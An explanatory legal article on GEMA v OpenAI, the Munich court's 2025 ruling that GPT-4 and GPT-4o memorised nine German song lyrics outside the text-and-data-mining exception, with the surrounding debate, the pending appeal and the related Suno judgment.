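# GEMA v OpenAI and the text-and-data-mining exception in German and EU copyright law

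## The mining exception and the lawsuit, 2019 to 2025

*GEMA v OpenAI* is a German copyright case about song lyrics and the language models behind ChatGPT. GEMA, Germany's collecting society for music, sued two OpenAI companies in Munich in November 2024. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court (Landgericht München I, or LG München I) held that the models contained unlicensed copies of nine lyrics and that the exception for text and data mining did not excuse them. Text and data mining is the automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. An appeal is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to the case tracker entry *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The question of whether the exception covers AI training at all has also reached the EU's Court of Justice in another case. In *Opinion of Advocate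 General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) took the view that as a rule it does. An Advocate General is an independent adviser to the court, and the opinion does not bind the judges.

EU directives require Member States to write certain rules into national law. A German court therefore applies the German Copyright Act (Urheberrechtsgesetz) but must interpret it in line with the directives it implements. The relevant directives here are the InfoSoc Directive of 2001, which defines copying, and the DSM Directive of 2019, which contains the text-and-data-mining exception.

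### What counts as a copy

Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive (*Directive 2001/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2001) gives authors the exclusive right to authorise or prohibit reproduction of their works. The right covers direct and indirect, temporary and permanent copies of all or part of a work, made "by any means and in any form".

Section 16 of the German Act carries this over. German courts define a reproduction as any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. LG München I restated this definition in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). The Court of Justice held in its 2009 *Infopaq* ruling that copying even eleven words can count as reproduction if they express the author's originality. The copier's purpose does not matter at this stage, as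 the legal scholar Philipp Hacker pointed out in Verfassungsblog's *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (2025). It becomes relevant only when the copier invokes an exception.

A company that downloads web pages to analyse them makes copies, so it needs a licence or an exception. An older exception, Section 44a of the German Act, permits temporary copies that are transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technical process and have no independent economic significance. A training dataset on a company's servers hardly fits that description. Some scholars wanted to read the reproduction right as covering only uses "of the work as the work", which would leave mining outside copyright altogether. The EU legislature preferred an express exception for the sake of legal certainty, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*.

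### The mining exception, condition by condition

The European Commission's draft of the DSM Directive proposed a text-and-data-mining exception for research only. The final text, *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), added another in Article 4 that anyone can use, including companies. Germany transposed Article 4 in 2021 as Section 44b of its Copyright Act.

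Article 2(2) defines mining as "any automated analytical technique" that examines digital text and data to produce information, including but not limited to patterns, trends and correlations. Section 44b(1) has nearly the same definition in the English translation from the legal information service juris. For example, a firm that copies ten thousand product reviews and computes which complaints tend to occur together is mining them. Mining facts and data that copyright does not protect requires no exception.

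The exception covers only "lawfully accessible" works. Under recital 18, part of the directive's preamble, these include works available to the public online. The recital does not specify what follows if the person who put a text online had no right to do so, which is a plausible situation with song lyrics.

Article 4(1) permits reproductions "for the purposes of text and data mining", and Section 44b(2) permits copying "in order to carry out" mining. A copy placed in a dataset so that a program can analyse it easily meets this purpose requirement. It is much less clear whether a copy that is created during the analysis and remains in its result also does. Most of the legal argument in Munich was about the difference between these two kinds of copy.

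Article 4(2) allows the miner to keep the copies for as long as mining requires. The German Act goes further and requires the miner to delete them once they are no longer needed for mining.

**The opt-out.** Under Article 4(3), the exception does not apply if the right holder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner", for instance by machine-readable means where the work is online. Section 44b(3) is worded more strictly, and a reservation for an online work takes effect only if it is machine-readable. What meets that requirement is disputed.

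Article 4 lifts right holders' control over copying but not over communication to the public, whereas Article 5, on teaching, lifts both. A chatbot operator therefore cannot rely on the mining exception to show users a protected text. Article 7(1) makes contract terms that override the research and teaching exceptions unenforceable, but it does not list Article 4. Miners do not have to pay right holders. The European Parliament and Council wrote in recital 17 that Member States should not provide compensation for mining, because the harm to right holders would be "minimal". They expected so little harm because only research bodies would benefit, but Article 4 is not limited to research bodies.

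The research exception is in Article 3 and, in German law, Section 60d. It covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine for scientific research. They may keep their copies to verify results, and right holders cannot opt out. To qualify, a research organisation must work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or pursue a public-interest mission that a Member State recognises. It does not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results.

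All of these exceptions are subject to the three-step test, which Article 7(2) takes over from the InfoSoc Directive. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the right holder. For lyrics, normal exploitation includes a licensing market. GEMA, through subsidiaries, licenses large music services to display the words while a song plays.

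### Training, weights and memorisation

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. Before training, developers cut the training texts into tokens and give each distinct token a number. During training, a program compares the model's prediction at every position in the texts with the token that actually follows, then slightly adjusts the model's weights to make that token more probable. The weights are the numbers that determine what the model outputs, and at the start they contain nothing useful. Developers later adjust them again, using chosen prompts with ideal answers and human ratings of the model's replies.

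When a user types a question, the trained model computes a probability for each possible next token. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often the system picks a token other than the most probable one.

A model can reproduce lyrics without a stored file of them, and a developer could not open the weights and read a verse. A popular lyric may appear on many web pages, and training on each copy adjusts the weights to make the same sequence more probable. This has a large effect on longer passages, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a model gives each correct token in a 200-token lyric a probability of 0.5, the chance of generating the whole text is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. At 0.99 per token, the chance is about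 13 percent, and always picking the most probable token would reproduce the text every time.

A trained model has memorised a text from its training data if it can output that text word for word or nearly so. Computer scientists call the output itself regurgitation. The distinction matters legally because, if the trained model is itself a copy, its operator may infringe copyright before any user asks for the text.

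### A rule of 2019 and the models that came later

The EU adopted the DSM Directive more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Article 4 of the directive does not mention artificial intelligence. When GEMA sued, it was still an open question whether the article covers the training of generative models, which produce new text.

The argument that the exception covers training starts from the definition of text and data mining. Hacker argued in Verfassungsblog that training is an automated technique that analyses text and generates information, which ends up encoded in the model. Recital 18 also names "the development of new applications or technologies" among the uses of mining. German material also supports this reading. LG München I noted that the legislature, in its reasons for Section 44b, expressly listed machine learning as a basic technology for AI. A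 summary of the reform by Hochschule Kaiserslautern (2021) gave artificial intelligence as an example of what the new permission was for.

On the narrower reading, mining means extracting information about works, and generative training goes well beyond that because its product can compete with the works used in training. In *Klärung und Anpassung 44b UrhG* (2024), Netzwerk Autorenrechte, an association of authors, called Section 44b a doubtful basis for such training and asked the legislature to clarify the rule and add a payment requirement.

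The wide view looks like the stronger reading of the text. "Any" technique and "not limited to" leave little room for a carve-out, and Hacker, who accepted the worry about competition, thought a new payment scheme would address it better. But the definition settles only whether training is mining, not whether every copy that results from training was made for the purposes of mining. Legal writers also disagreed about copies inside the model, partly because they started from different assumptions about the facts, in the view of LG München I. A Budapest court had by then referred the question about training to the Court of Justice in a press publisher's case against Google, though Hacker expected that the Court could decide it without ruling on the status of the model itself.

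### The parties and their arguments

GEMA manages the rights of composers, lyricists and music publishers by licensing their works and passing on the fees. By its own count, it represents around 100,000 members in Germany and more than two million right holders worldwide. In September 2024 it presented a licence model for generative AI. On 13 November 2024 it sued OpenAI Ireland Ltd, which has run ChatGPT for users in the European Economic Area since December 2023, and the American company OpenAI, LLC, which ran the service for them before then.

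GEMA described the action as a test case. It said it chose lyrics because anyone can compare two texts, while disputes over whether one melody plagiarises another require lengthy evidence. GEMA wanted a licence fee, not an end to AI training on its repertoire.

The nine lyrics, all well known in Germany, are Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Bochum" and "Männer", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", Jan Vetter's "Junge", "36 Grad" by Inga Humpe and three co-writers, and Rolf Zuckowski's "Es schneit", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist". Neither side disputed that OpenAI had trained on them. GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the words of a given song were, and received recognisable but altered versions. They used GPT-4 and custom assistants built on GPT-4o, with web search switched off. They had set up those assistants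 as "experts on song lyrics", which OpenAI later used against them.

GEMA claimed that both the models and the chatbot's answers infringed copyright. It argued that the models had memorised the lyrics completely, and that the errors in the answers came only from the randomness OpenAI adds when it picks tokens. It also argued that the mining exception did not cover copies inside a model, because they are permanent and serve no further analysis. Even if it did, GEMA said, it had opted out for its members, who had authorised it to do so in May 2022. It asked for an injunction, information about uses and revenue, and damages. It also claimed that attributing garbled lyrics to the original writers violated their personality rights.

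According to LG München I's record, OpenAI first argued that its models contained no copy of the lyrics. It said the weights reflect patterns across the entire training set, and nobody can point to a set of numbers in them that embodies "Atemlos". It also said that a particular sequence of words acquires a probability only when the model processes a user's prompt, so "memorisation" is just another word for regurgitation. OpenAI accused GEMA of provoking the outputs by testing prompts repeatedly, and called the altered lyrics hallucinations, meaning text the model had made up.

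OpenAI argued that even if the models contained copies, the mining exception covered them. It said the legislature had wanted to allow AI training, so the exception would defeat its own purpose unless it covered every copy that training produces. It added that such copies would not be permanent, since they would last only as long as the model stayed in operation. OpenAI also invoked the research exception, arguing that the group's parent organisation was a non-profit that conducted research. It denied that GEMA had validly opted out, saying that its crawlers had respected robots.txt, the file that specifies what automated visitors may collect from a website, and that GEMA's own notice was neither timely nor machine-readable.

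OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the chatbot's answers because their prompts started the process. It also argued that no known method could make a model unlearn a particular text, so an injunction against copies in the model might force it to withdraw ChatGPT from Germany over what it called a "rare bug". GEMA put the share of memorised training data at one percent or more, which would be a very large amount of text given the size of the dataset.

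GEMA also asked the Munich judges to suspend the case and refer it to the Court of Justice. The judges heard the parties on 29 September 2025 and ruled six weeks later without a referral.

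## The Munich judgment of 11 November 2025

LG München I decided nearly every point for GEMA. It first considered the factual question of whether OpenAI's models contained the nine lyrics. GEMA's claim about the models depended on the answer.

### Proof that the models had memorised the lyrics

LG München I began with computer science research, citing several studies, including one from 2021 by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, for the finding that models can contain training texts and that people can extract them. Researchers who do not know the training data can measure a model's certainty about each token, which tends to be very high for memorised text. Where the training data are known, the court considered it sufficient to compare them with the model's answers, provided the prompts are simple and the text is long enough. It made that comparison because OpenAI did not dispute that it had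 trained on the lyrics.

GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot for the words of a song, then for the chorus or the first and second verses. For "Atemlos", "Bochum", "Junge", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist", the answers contained so much of the original that the court saw no room for doubt. The answers for the other four songs mixed real and invented text. The chatbot gave the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" word for word and then made up a verse. It reproduced the first four lines of "Männer" (15 words), the first verse and chorus of "Über den Wolken", and the chorus of "Es schneit" with different punctuation.

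OpenAI tried to show that a user can make a chatbot say almost anything. It submitted a riddle of 13 tasks, each with a one-word answer, and told the chatbot to join the answers into a sentence. One task asked for another word for "without breath", another for six times six, and another for the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup. The result combined words from the choruses of "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The judges thought this helped GEMA, because if it takes 13 leading questions to provoke a lyric, a user who simply asks for the words of a song has not provoked the output.

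The court also ruled out coincidence, because the lyrics were too long and complex. The judgment contains no figures on this, but a simple calculation illustrates the point. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it reproduces a 100-token verse verbatim with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. At 0.5 per token, which is still high for a model that has learned only the general patterns of German songs, the probability is about 8 in 10³¹. OpenAI had complained that GEMA tested its prompts repeatedly, but even a million attempts would raise the probability only to about 8 in 10²⁵.

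The opening of "Männer" is weaker evidence than a full verse of "Über den Wolken", because a shorter passage is more likely to come out right by chance. With a 0.5 probability of getting each token right, a model would produce a correct sequence of 15 tokens about once in 33,000 attempts. The court nevertheless wrote later in the judgment that the models had taken over the lyrics completely. For the four songs with partly invented answers, this claim goes further than the passages the court analysed.

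### Why the weights count as a copy

The German definition of a reproduction requires a physical fixation that can make the work perceptible. OpenAI denied that the weights fixed any lyric. It argued that with every earlier technology, an expert could point to the data that represented a particular work, even if that data was fragmented.

LG München I replied that the law does not require a separable set of data. The InfoSoc Directive covers copies "in any form", and the judges read it as neutral between technologies. They compared the weights to an MP3 file, which is still a copy even though it discards the parts of a recording that people cannot hear. They also mentioned a type of JPEG that scatters the information about an image through the file.

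Some scholars had inferred a separability requirement from rulings of the Court of Justice. The judges traced the idea to a case about the taste of a cheese spread, in which that court held that authorities must be able to identify a protected object clearly and precisely. The judges thought this ruling concerned what counts as a work and did not narrow the concept of a copy.

The court therefore left open how memorisation works inside the model. It did not matter whether the model was described as storing a lyric or, as OpenAI preferred, as reflecting patterns in the training data. It was enough that training had enabled the model to generate probable token sequences that recognisably reproduce the lyrics.

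The second part of the definition caused less difficulty, since a user could read the lyrics on a screen by asking the chatbot a simple question. OpenAI argued that the text also had to be repeatable, citing a provision on sound and image recordings. The judges answered that the legislature had added this provision in 1965 only to make clear that records and tapes count as copies. GEMA had in any case submitted further chatbot answers for all nine songs, some of them obtained by asking for the guitar chords and then for the words.

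Under this test, a court infers what is in the weights from what the model can output. That works well when a short question produces a long text, because the question supplies almost none of the words. The test would be harder to apply if a user had to type in half the lyric to get the other half, but the court did not have such a case before it. Legal scholars have since disagreed about whether the weights are a copy, as Förster (2026) noted in a lecture on the judgment.

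### One lyric in three phases

The judges thought that much of the legal debate had wrongly treated copies made at different stages alike. Following an article by the legal scholar Gerald Spindler and the Hamburg Regional Court's 2024 ruling in the *LAION* case, they distinguished between building the training data, training the model and later using it. Reinhard Mey's song "Über den Wolken", for example, went through all three stages.

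To build the training data, a crawler copies a web page that contains the lyric, and developers convert the page into machine-readable text. OpenAI named Common Crawl, which offers a large free collection of web data, as the main collector. These copies are reproductions, but the mining exception can cover them because they only prepare a later analysis. LG München I expressly held that this also applies when the analysis is the training of an AI model. GEMA had not sued over these copies, so the judges did not examine whether OpenAI met the conditions of the exception.

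The training program analyses Mey's text along with many others. It may derive information from his text about sentence structure, common expressions, the relations between words, and even word choice and repetition. Copyright does not protect such information, so storing it in the weights does not infringe copyright. But the training of GPT-4 and GPT-4o also fixed Mey's words in the weights. The court treated this as a further reproduction, which the text-and-data-mining exception did not cover.

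When a user asks for a song's lyrics, displaying them creates one copy in the working memory of the user's device and another in the chat history on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI had not explained how these copies could serve text and data mining. It also makes the lyrics available to the public, which the mining exception never permits.

### Why the exception did not cover memorised lyrics

OpenAI argued that lawmakers wanted to allow AI training and so must have allowed every copy it produces. LG München I accepted the first half of this argument. It agreed that EU lawmakers had known about AI training, which the Commission discussed in a communication of April 2018, and added that the exception would extend to new technology even if lawmakers had not known about it.

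The judges rejected the second half because of how they understood the exception's purpose. Automated analysis needs no permission from the author, but making the copy that the program analyses does, and the exception removes that requirement. The exception does little harm to authors because the copy serves only the analysis and does not replace the work for any reader. In the court's view, this is also why the law does not entitle authors to payment.

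A memorised lyric does not prepare for any analysis, because no program goes on to analyse it. Article 4 permits copies made "for the purposes of" mining, and the judges read Section 44b as requiring that the copy be necessary for mining. OpenAI had said that its models were not designed to regenerate training data. That statement counted against the company, because it meant that the company had not made the copies for mining or for any other purpose. The court added that deliberate copies would also have fallen outside the exception, since they would not have served any further analysis.

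The judges also reasoned that a copy of a lyric in the model harms the author's ability to exploit the lyric, while extracting information from it does not. They pointed to the recitals of the DSM Directive, which call for a high level of copyright protection and assume that right holders can continue to license uses that no exception covers.

The argument from purpose is the stronger of the two. Every copy that needs an exception interferes with the author's exclusive right, so interference alone cannot show that the exception does not apply. The court would have needed evidence that copies in the weights cost lyricists money, but it made no findings about lost licences or income. The argument from purpose needs no such evidence because it rests on the wording.

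LG München I also declined to apply the exception by analogy. A court can extend a rule to a case outside its wording if the legislature left an unintended gap and the interests at stake are comparable. The court was willing to assume a gap, since lawmakers may not have known about memorisation, but it did not find the interests comparable. The exception deals with copies that pose no danger to the exploitation of a work, and lawmakers assumed in recital 17 that any harm would be minimal. Extending it to lasting copies in a model would leave authors without control or payment and make them bear the whole risk of memorisation, although that risk comes entirely from the operators of the models. The judges noted that lawyers were discussing a new exception for training such models, with payment for authors, but that it was not yet law.

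### How far the holding goes

Law firms have described the result in different ways. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich*, the court held that using copyrighted lyrics to train generative models without a licence violates German law. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025) similarly described training language models with copyrighted works as infringement. De Bandt's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* gave a narrower reading, in which the text-and-data-mining exception may apply to training, but only insofar as it does not result in memorisation.

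De Bandt's version matches the judgment. LG München I wrote that language models fall in principle within the scope of the exception, but refused to apply it where training, as in this case, had reproduced works as well as extracted information. One headnote in the published version, added by an editor, suggests a wider holding because it denies the exception to copies made during training without mentioning memorisation. The paragraph it refers to contains that qualification.

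One passage in the judgment gives some support to the wide reading. The judges wrote that if the state of the art cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works. OpenAI had said that it could not completely prevent its models from generating training data, and the court recorded that research had found no comprehensive solution. A future claimant could combine these statements to argue that all training on protected texts needs a licence.

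The court held that a lyric fixed in a model's weights, which the model recognisably reproduces in answer to simple prompts, is a copy outside the text-and-data-mining exception. It did not hold that a company needs a licence for training that leaves no such copy. Nor did it find that memorisation is unavoidable, and GEMA itself had argued that OpenAI could train on data from which it had effectively removed duplicates. The result did not depend on whether memorisation is unavoidable, because the judges had already found that these models had memorised these lyrics. The decision concerns only the nine lyrics, as the European Audiovisual Observatory pointed out.

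### The other defences

The judges found that the exception's purpose requirement was not met, so they did not have to decide whether GEMA had validly opted out. They rejected OpenAI's remaining defences fairly quickly.

The research exception did not apply because OpenAI had not claimed to reinvest all its profits in research or to have a recognised public-interest mission. OpenAI also argued that the lyrics were incidental to the enormous training dataset. German law allows copying a work that is incidental to the main subject of a reproduction, but LG München I held that the main subject must itself be a work, and OpenAI had not explained why a training dataset would be one.

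OpenAI argued that right holders who put lyrics online without technical barriers had consented to the usual uses, including training. GEMA denied that the right holders had made the lyrics freely available. The court held that, either way, authors did not have to expect training, and even less copies inside a model, which OpenAI itself called a "rare bug". Implied consent would also defeat the limits of the mining exception.

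OpenAI's warning that it might have to withdraw its service from Germany did not persuade the judges. They observed that other companies offer similar technology and that OpenAI could take a licence. They refused a six-month transition period because GEMA had sent OpenAI a formal warning on 6 November 2024. OpenAI estimated that training a new model takes six months, so it could have trained one in the meantime.

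A German court may let an infringer pay compensation instead of stopping only if the infringer was not at fault. The judges found OpenAI at least negligent. The 2021 study by Carlini and colleagues had found more than 600 verbatim passages from the training data of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI had helped to confirm the finding, and one co-author worked there at the time. The judges accepted that no higher court had settled the legal questions, but they thought this uncertainty gave OpenAI reason to expect that it might lose.

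### Responsibility for the chatbot's answers

LG München I held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the answers. OpenAI had designed the models, chosen the training data and trained them, while the prompts in the case did little more than name a song. The content of the answers came from the models. The court therefore refused to compare ChatGPT to an online recording service, where the user decides what to record, or to a platform that hosts other people's material.

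The judges left room for a different result where a user provokes an output, in which case control over the copying could pass to the user. They presumably had prompts like the 13-part riddle in mind, but they did not say how to distinguish provoking an output from asking for one.

The invented passages did not help OpenAI, because the test was whether creative elements of the original remained recognisable. The court found that even the 15 words from "Männer" were original enough to be protected, after examining the repetition at the start of each line and the contrast between outward strength and inner fragility. OpenAI could not rely on the exceptions for quotation and pastiche, because a model does not engage with a work intellectually or artistically. The private-copying exception was open only to natural persons.

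### The orders and the dismissed claim

LG München I prohibited both OpenAI companies from reproducing the nine lyrics in language models, in whole or in part, as they had done in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It also prohibited them from copying the lyrics in a chatbot's answers or making them available there, including in altered form. Each violation can lead to a fine of up to €250,000. OpenAI had stopped offering GPT-4 in the German version of ChatGPT in April 2025, but German law presumes that a past infringement will be repeated. OpenAI could have rebutted this presumption only by giving a binding undertaking backed by a penalty, and it had not done so.

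The companies must also disclose the extent of the infringements and the revenue from them. The American company's disclosure must go back to the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The court declared them liable for damages but did not set an amount, because GEMA needs this information to calculate its loss. Once the judgment is final, GEMA may publish the orders on a quarter of a page in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at OpenAI's expense.

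GEMA lost its personality-rights claim over the garbled lyrics and has to bear 20 percent of the costs. For "36 Grad" and "Junge", the chatbot had named the bands and not the lyricists, so it had not falsely attributed the texts to the lyricists. For the other songs, the judges held that the right protects people from having someone else's work attributed to them, whereas these answers were altered versions of the writers' own texts, similar enough to infringe copyright. The judges also saw no serious damage to the writers' reputations and thought the ban on the outputs was sufficient protection.

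### No referral, and the appeal

GEMA had asked for a referral to the Court of Justice because it feared that the Budapest reference in the dispute with Google described the technology too imprecisely. A court of first instance may refer questions of EU law but does not have to. LG München I declined because it had no doubts about the reproduction right and thought that memorised lyrics clearly fell outside the mining exception. It also trusted the Court of Justice to grasp the central problem in the Budapest case even if the reference was imprecise.

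This confidence is hard to reconcile with the judges' discussion of negligence, where they acknowledged that the highest courts had not clarified the scope of either the reproduction right or the exception, and that no clearly dominant opinion had formed. They were entitled to decide the case themselves, but their certainty does not settle the question for other courts.

The judgment is not final. GEMA can enforce the injunction during the appeal only if it provides security of €200,000 for each of the two prohibitions. OpenAI had asked the court for much more, based on the profits it expected to lose in the roughly 18 months before an appeal hearing. The judges replied that OpenAI could train a new model in six months and had not substantiated its figures.

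The appeal is now before the Munich Higher Regional Court under file number 6 U 3662/25 e. According to the news report *KI-Urteil* (2026), it was still pending on 31 July 2026, when LG München I (2026) also ruled against the music generator Suno. If OpenAI's estimate of 18 months is right, the hearing will take place around May 2027.

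## Support, criticism and later rulings, November 2025 to November 2026

While the appeal was pending, scholars argued in particular about the Munich judgment's findings that a lyric in a model's weights is a copy and that the mining exception does not cover such a copy. If the first finding is wrong, GEMA's claim about the models fails and OpenAI needs no exception to defend them. GEMA's claim about the chatbot's answers does not depend on either finding, since the exception never permits showing a lyric to the public.

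### Are memorised lyrics a copy?

Andres Guadamuz, a copyright scholar at the University of Sussex, disliked some of the court's language but accepted in *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* on TechnoLlama that there had been a reproduction. The reproduction right already covers digitisation, compression and thumbnails, though none of these looks like traditional copying. On this argument, a model's weights are no different in principle from bits on a hard drive.

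*Copyright in Formaldehyde*, published on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, argued that the judges had misread how machine learning works and mislabelled memorisation as reproduction. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, examined whether a "probabilistic, non-perceptible encoding" should count as a reproduction. Guadamuz later sounded closer to the critics. In *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* (2026), he wrote that training produces a model "which does not contain any copies as such", and compared it to a person who reads a text in one country and recites it in another. This is compatible with his earlier statement if he was now describing models in general and had earlier been describing lyrics that a particular model can recite, but he did not draw that distinction.

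The point about perceptibility is weak. People also need software to hear an MP3 file, and the German definition of a reproduction includes fixations that make a work perceptible only indirectly. The argument that weights hold only statistics does not help much either. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) agreed that weights store statistical relationships learned from the training data, but explained that for a memorised text those relationships are strong enough that the model could generate it. They pointed to recent research that extracted verbatim or near-verbatim text of some copyrighted works from some models. That finding contradicts the claim that models never contain training texts, but does not support the claim that they contain all of them.

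The harder objection is that a model's output is a matter of probability. A player turns an MP3 file into the same song every time, whereas a model's probability of producing a lyric depends on the prompt and the settings. A language model of the usual design also gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability above zero, including texts it has never processed. If a court asked only whether a model could produce a text, it would have to find that the model contained a copy of everything ever written. LG München I avoided this by looking for long, recognisable passages in answer to simple prompts, but it did not say how probable an output has to be for the model to contain a copy.

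Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, and Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale, expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a particular work only if that work is straightforward to extract. They called this result unsatisfying as policy but the most likely one under current law. They write mainly about American law, and Lemley disclosed that he had represented AI companies in several copyright cases, though none at the time of writing. Under their test, the Munich result would probably stand for the songs where a plain request produced most of the lyric. It is less likely to stand for "Männer", where the chatbot gave 15 correct words and invented the rest.

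American courts have not yet decided the question. Lemley and Cooper write that these courts have generally rejected the broader claim that a model is an infringing adaptation of everything in its training data. Taylor Wessing (2025) noted that the judge in *Kadrey v Meta*, a 2025 case brought by book authors, considered memorisation only as a risk to the market for the books.

The English High Court held in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, also in November 2025, that Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images, was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Lemley and Cooper described this ruling and the Munich court's as opposites. *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the journalists' union magazine The Freelance, said the English ruling directly contradicted the Munich court's approach.

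The results conflict, but the Munich test applies work by work. A model that cannot recognisably reproduce a given photograph would contain no copy of it under that test either. The two courts could therefore both be right about their own models, unless the English ruling meant that weights are never a copy, whatever the model outputs. The Munich judges have the better argument on the narrower question of texts that a model reproduces almost whole from a short prompt, because the prompt does not supply the words, so they must come from the model.

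### Can mining produce a memorised copy lawfully?

A memorised lyric could be a lawful copy if the developer made it "for the purposes of" text and data mining, and the think tank Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) welcomed the clarity of the court's answer on this point. It objected to commentators who read the judgment as excluding AI training from the exception. In its view, the judges had confirmed that the exception covers training unless the training leads to memorisation. Eleonora Rosati had made a similar argument a month before the ruling in *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025), published on the intellectual property blog The IPKat. She argued that the exceptions have their own limits, separate from the three-step test.

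A guest author made the opposing case on the same blog, The IPKat, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*. The author argued that the definition of mining covers both collecting lawfully accessible data and copying it while developing an algorithm that estimates probabilities. On this view, memorisation is an unintentional error that appears when someone later uses the model, and the law may treat it as an incidental inclusion.

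LG München I had already rejected OpenAI's defence that the lyrics were incidental to the dataset. A later post on The IPKat cited another Advocate General's remark that incidental copies are still copies, and suggested that it might be useful in the memorisation debate. But the remark concerns the reproduction right, not whether an exception applies to the incidental copy.

The time limit on keeping copies is more useful. Developers can delete a dataset when training ends, but they cannot easily delete a lyric from the weights, as OpenAI had argued. If the exception covered the lyric in the weights, the time limit would either mean nothing or require the developer to delete the whole model as soon as the analysis was over. The limit makes sense only if the exception is confined to copies used for the analysis, which is how the Munich judges read it. The legislature may not have had weights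 in mind, but that would be a reason to write a new rule and would not show that the existing one covers them.

The critics' strongest objection is that training has no separate step in which a developer copies a lyric. When the program processes a line of "Über den Wolken", a single adjustment of the weights may both improve the model's handling of German rhyme and make Reinhard Mey's next word more probable. On the Munich court's reading, the first effect is permitted analysis and the second contributes to an unlawful copy, so a developer can start training lawfully and discover months later that part of the result infringes copyright.

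Developers can partly predict which works a model will memorise. Repetition in the training data encourages memorisation, so a famous song is a much greater risk than an obscure blog post. Developers can remove duplicates before training and test the model for well-known texts before release. These steps don't eliminate the risk, and the Munich judges assigned what remains to the developer. That is defensible as long as the consequence is limited to the works the model has memorised. One passage of the judgment suggests that unavoidable memorisation of a few songs would make training on every protected text unlawful, which would be much harder to defend.

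### The three-step test and the decision not to refer

The three-step test added little in Munich because the court had already found that the text-and-data-mining exception did not cover memorised copies. The test would become important if a higher court disagreed. GEMA could then argue that such copies conflict with the market for licensed lyrics or unreasonably harm the writers.

The guest author on The IPKat objected to general conclusions of this kind. The test requires case-by-case proof that a use *unreasonably* harms *legitimate* interests, which the author thought called for economic analysis more than legal opinion. This is a fair criticism of the Munich judgment, which contains no such analysis. A claimant would need to show, for instance, that people who get lyrics from a chatbot stop using the licensed services that display them.

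The lack of a reference to the Court of Justice is a separate weakness. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, later shared GEMA's doubts about the Budapest court's reference in *Like Company v Google*. In its comment on the case, the society called the reference "factually murky" and said that it mixed up chatbots, language models and search engines. It also said that the reference did not consistently identify the right at stake, which was the special right of press publishers, not authors' copyright.

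The society urged the Court to be cautious and did not side with GEMA on licensing. It warned that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which non-European multinationals offer AI as a service, without resolving how creators consent or share in the revenue. But its criticism makes the Munich court's decision not to refer its case look worse. In *GEMA v OpenAI* neither side disputed that the lyrics were in the training data, and the judges had the prompts and answers. A reference from Munich could have put the question about memorisation to the Court on facts that the Budapest case lacked.

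The *LAION* case, also in Germany, is unlikely to fill the gap. Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training* reported that the Higher Regional Court expressly confined its reasoning on appeal to steps taken before training. The case is now before the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

### The judgment against Suno

On 31 July 2026 the chamber that had decided *GEMA v OpenAI* applied its reasoning to music, in a case GEMA had brought against Suno, an American company whose program turns short text prompts into songs. GEMA had sued after Suno did not answer a licensing request. According to Conventus Law, the claim concerned the music, not the lyrics. It covered the refrain of "Mambo No. 5" and five other compositions: "Forever Young", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Daddy Cool" and "Atemlos". Of the six songs, only "Atemlos" had also featured in the OpenAI case.

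Suno had trained its models in the United States on millions of complete recordings, including these six works. It took the recordings from YouTube by circumventing a download restriction called the Rolling Cipher. Before training, it converted them into numerical tokens and rounded the values, which discarded fine detail. Suno argued that the trained models' parameters could not hold even 1 percent of the training data. The judges answered that GEMA had claimed only that the model stored these six works.

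To prove memorisation, GEMA had entered a song's lyrics, title and a style, without specifying the melody, harmony or rhythm. Suno said the lyrics had influenced the output. The judges accepted that stressed syllables have to fall on stressed beats, but reasoned that a composer can set the same words to an entirely different tune, so the original melody could only have come from the model.

GEMA had repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times. The judges did not regard this as steering, because repeating a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. They were right about that, and a long melody is unlikely to recur by chance even in 176 attempts. But the number of attempts needed does affect how accessible a song is. If a prompt succeeds once in 176 attempts on average, a user needs about 122 attempts for a 50% chance of hearing the song. Lemley and Cooper would probably not call that straightforward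 to extract.

Based on these figures, the court rejected GEMA's claim under the right of making available, since users could not get the songs at a time of their choosing. But it still held that Suno had communicated the works to the public by offering a model that kept them ready for retrieval.

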